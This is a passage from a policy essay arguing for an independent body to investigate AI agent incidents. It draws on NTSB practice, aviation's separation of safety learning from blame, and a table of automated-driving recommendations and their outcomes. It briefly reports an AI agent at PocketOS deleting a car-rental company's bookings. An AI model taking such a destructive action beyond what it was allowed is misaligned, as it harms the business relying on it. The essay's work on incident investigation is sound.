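An independent investigator could choose its own questions, demand evidence from several companies at once and publish the answers. According to Mondaq, the evidence after an agent causes harm is spread among parties who benefit from different interpretations of it. At PocketOS, for example, Crane had the agent's messages, Railway had the records of the deletion, and Cursor and Anthropic may each have had logs. The public learned how this evidence was connected only because Crane and Railway argued about it in public.

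There are four serious objections to creating such a body.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece supporting better near-miss reporting, concedes that protected logs and careful reports require expertise and infrastructure. If only the largest laboratories can afford them, smaller research teams will find and share fewer dangerous failures. The article suggests common templates and shared testing facilities. An investigator would also have to be selective, as the NTSB is with road crashes. People would probably learn more from a few thorough investigations a year than from hundreds of short ones.

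Publishing a full account of an attack can help the next attacker and expose private data in the logs. Eurasia Review proposes confidential technical reports for the authorities and the affected organisations, and public summaries of what happened, what the investigation could not establish and what has changed. This seems workable, but someone other than the company should decide what is too dangerous to publish.

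The people who best understand a model usually work for its developer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce even for experts. The NTSB has long needed manufacturers' expertise too, so it lets them join an investigation as "parties" and contribute their engineers if they follow its rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the Mountain View investigation for releasing information about the crash without permission, and continued without Tesla as a party.

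Transport investigators, data-protection authorities and financial regulators already examine failures in their own fields, and several of them may have a claim to the same case. A new body for investigating AI failures would waste effort if it repeated the NTSB's work on car crashes. But none of the existing bodies was responsible for finding out why an AI agent deleted a car-rental company's bookings. The new body could take the cases that nobody else covers and lend its specialists to the existing bodies.

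Governments could also start with smaller measures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST for other incidents. It also recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This would pay for investigations without a new agency, and insurers have an interest in finding the cause. However, it would leave out anyone without insurance, and insurers have no obvious reason to publish findings their competitors could use. Trout also has a commercial interest in the proposal because he works for a company that insures AI.

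### Why aviation separates learning from blame

Under international rules, the sole objective of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The practical reason is that investigators need people to talk. A flight recorder cannot show that a pilot misread an instrument, and she is much less likely to admit it to someone who can take away her licence.

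The United States applies the same idea to small mistakes. Pilots and others can report them to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. If the Federal Aviation Administration later learns of the violation by other means, it generally does not penalize anyone who reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

A court decides whether the defendant broke a duty and can stop once it has an answer, but a safety investigator has to keep going, because the mechanic, the manager and the designer may each have left a weakness that remains.

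Victims can reasonably object to this arrangement. A mother whose daughter has died may want to know who is responsible, and learning that the system as a whole had weaknesses won't satisfy her. She may also need the investigators' evidence in court, but in the United States she can't use the NTSB's report there. Victims' lawyers also can't join the NTSB's investigation as parties, although the manufacturer's engineers can.

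Robodebt shows how informing the public and prosecuting officials can conflict within a single investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission compelled officials to make admissions that gave the public a fuller account of the scheme, but a criminal court could not use them. It is hard to call this compulsion a mistake, since without it there might have been neither an account nor a prosecution. But a victim could fairly feel that the officials had protected themselves by telling the truth.

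The conflict shrinks if the law protects what people say and leaves the physical evidence available to everyone. American rules partly do this by keeping the NTSB's analysis and finding of probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, while allowing courts to see its investigators' factual reports. For an AI agent, an equivalent rule would let a victim's lawyer obtain the logs, permissions and approval records, but only safety investigators would have access to an engineer's frank interview about why nobody read the alerts.

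Companies' own lawyers may discourage them from sharing their findings. National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct their investigations where appropriate, so that the results stay legally privileged. This is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but if every company does it, nobody outside those companies will be able to read the most honest accounts of AI failures.

When a passenger dies on an international flight, the airline must pay compensation up to a set amount even if it was not at fault. Families can therefore receive some money without waiting for anyone to prove fault, so they are harmed less by the separation of safety investigation from blame. Britain's insurance rule for self-driving cars works similarly. People harmed by software agents have no such arrangement, so it would be unfair to give companies aviation's protection from blame and leave victims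 to prove fault without the evidence. Macrae's proposal to protect shared safety data needs to be paired with a rule on compensation.

### What happened to the NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB's recommendations are a good test of whether case findings change anything, because each one specifies who should do what. The board cannot force anyone to comply, but by its own count, recipients act on roughly four out of five of its recommendations across all kinds of transport. They have acted on a much smaller share of its recommendations on automated driving. The table covers the six from the Tempe crash and the main ones from the two Tesla crashes, with outcomes as of 2025.

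| Crash and year of report | Recommendation | Addressed to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2017 | Let driver assistance work only in the conditions it was designed for | Tesla and five other carmakers | Not adopted by Tesla, which added some checks in its 2023 recall |
| Williston, 2017 | Find a better way to detect whether drivers are paying attention | The same six | Partly adopted by Tesla, which began to use a camera inside the car in 2021 |
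| Tempe, 2019 | Require developers to submit safety self-assessments, and evaluate them (two recommendations) | NHTSA | Not adopted; submission remained voluntary |
| Tempe, 2019 | Require an application to test, and have experts review it (two recommendations) | Arizona | Not adopted; a 2021 law asks operators of driverless cars for written assurances |
| Tempe, 2019 | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to require such applications | The association of motor vehicle administrators | Largely adopted; its guidelines favour permits, but each state decides |
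| Tempe, 2019 | Complete a safety management system | Uber | Begun, but Uber agreed to sell its self-driving group in December 2020 |
| Mountain View, 2020 | Examine whether Autopilot's limits and its likely misuse create an unreasonable risk | NHTSA | Adopted in substance; an investigation from August 2021 led to the 2023 recall |
| Mountain View, 2020 | Help to develop a standard for monitoring drivers, then require carmakers to meet it | NHTSA | Left open; no federal requirement |

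Even the successes are hard to credit to the NTSB. NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation eighteen months after the board had asked for one, and cited a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles as the reason. Uber had rewritten its braking software, restored the second operator and started work on safety management before the NTSB published its report. One of its cars had just killed someone, and it had to persuade officials in Pennsylvania before it could test again. The crash seems to have changed Uber more than the findings did, although the company worked with investigators throughout and may have learned from them.

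Most of the recommendations that failed would have required a public authority to check a company's plans before anything went wrong. NHTSA and Arizona both preferred to let companies test and to act afterwards. That position is defensible, since the NTSB admitted that no thorough study had shown that permits make testing safer. But it meant that a company could test in Arizona in 2025 without any expert having asked how it would keep its operators awake and watching.

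In September 2017, the board asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. The Key Largo crash happened nineteen months later, on a road that ended at an ordinary intersection. Such a restriction might well have prevented McGee from using Autopilot there. But he might still have dropped his phone and reached for it while driving the car himself, so nobody can be certain that Benavides Leon would have lived.

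The five other carmakers had replied to the NTSB by early 2020. In October 2021, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla still had not formally responded. American law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer an NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal, but it does not require this of private companies. Lawmakers could extend the duty to companies without giving investigators the power to order changes. If that duty had already applied, Tesla would have had to explain in public, more than a year before the Key Largo crash, why it was leaving Autopilot available on roads like the one where the crash happened.
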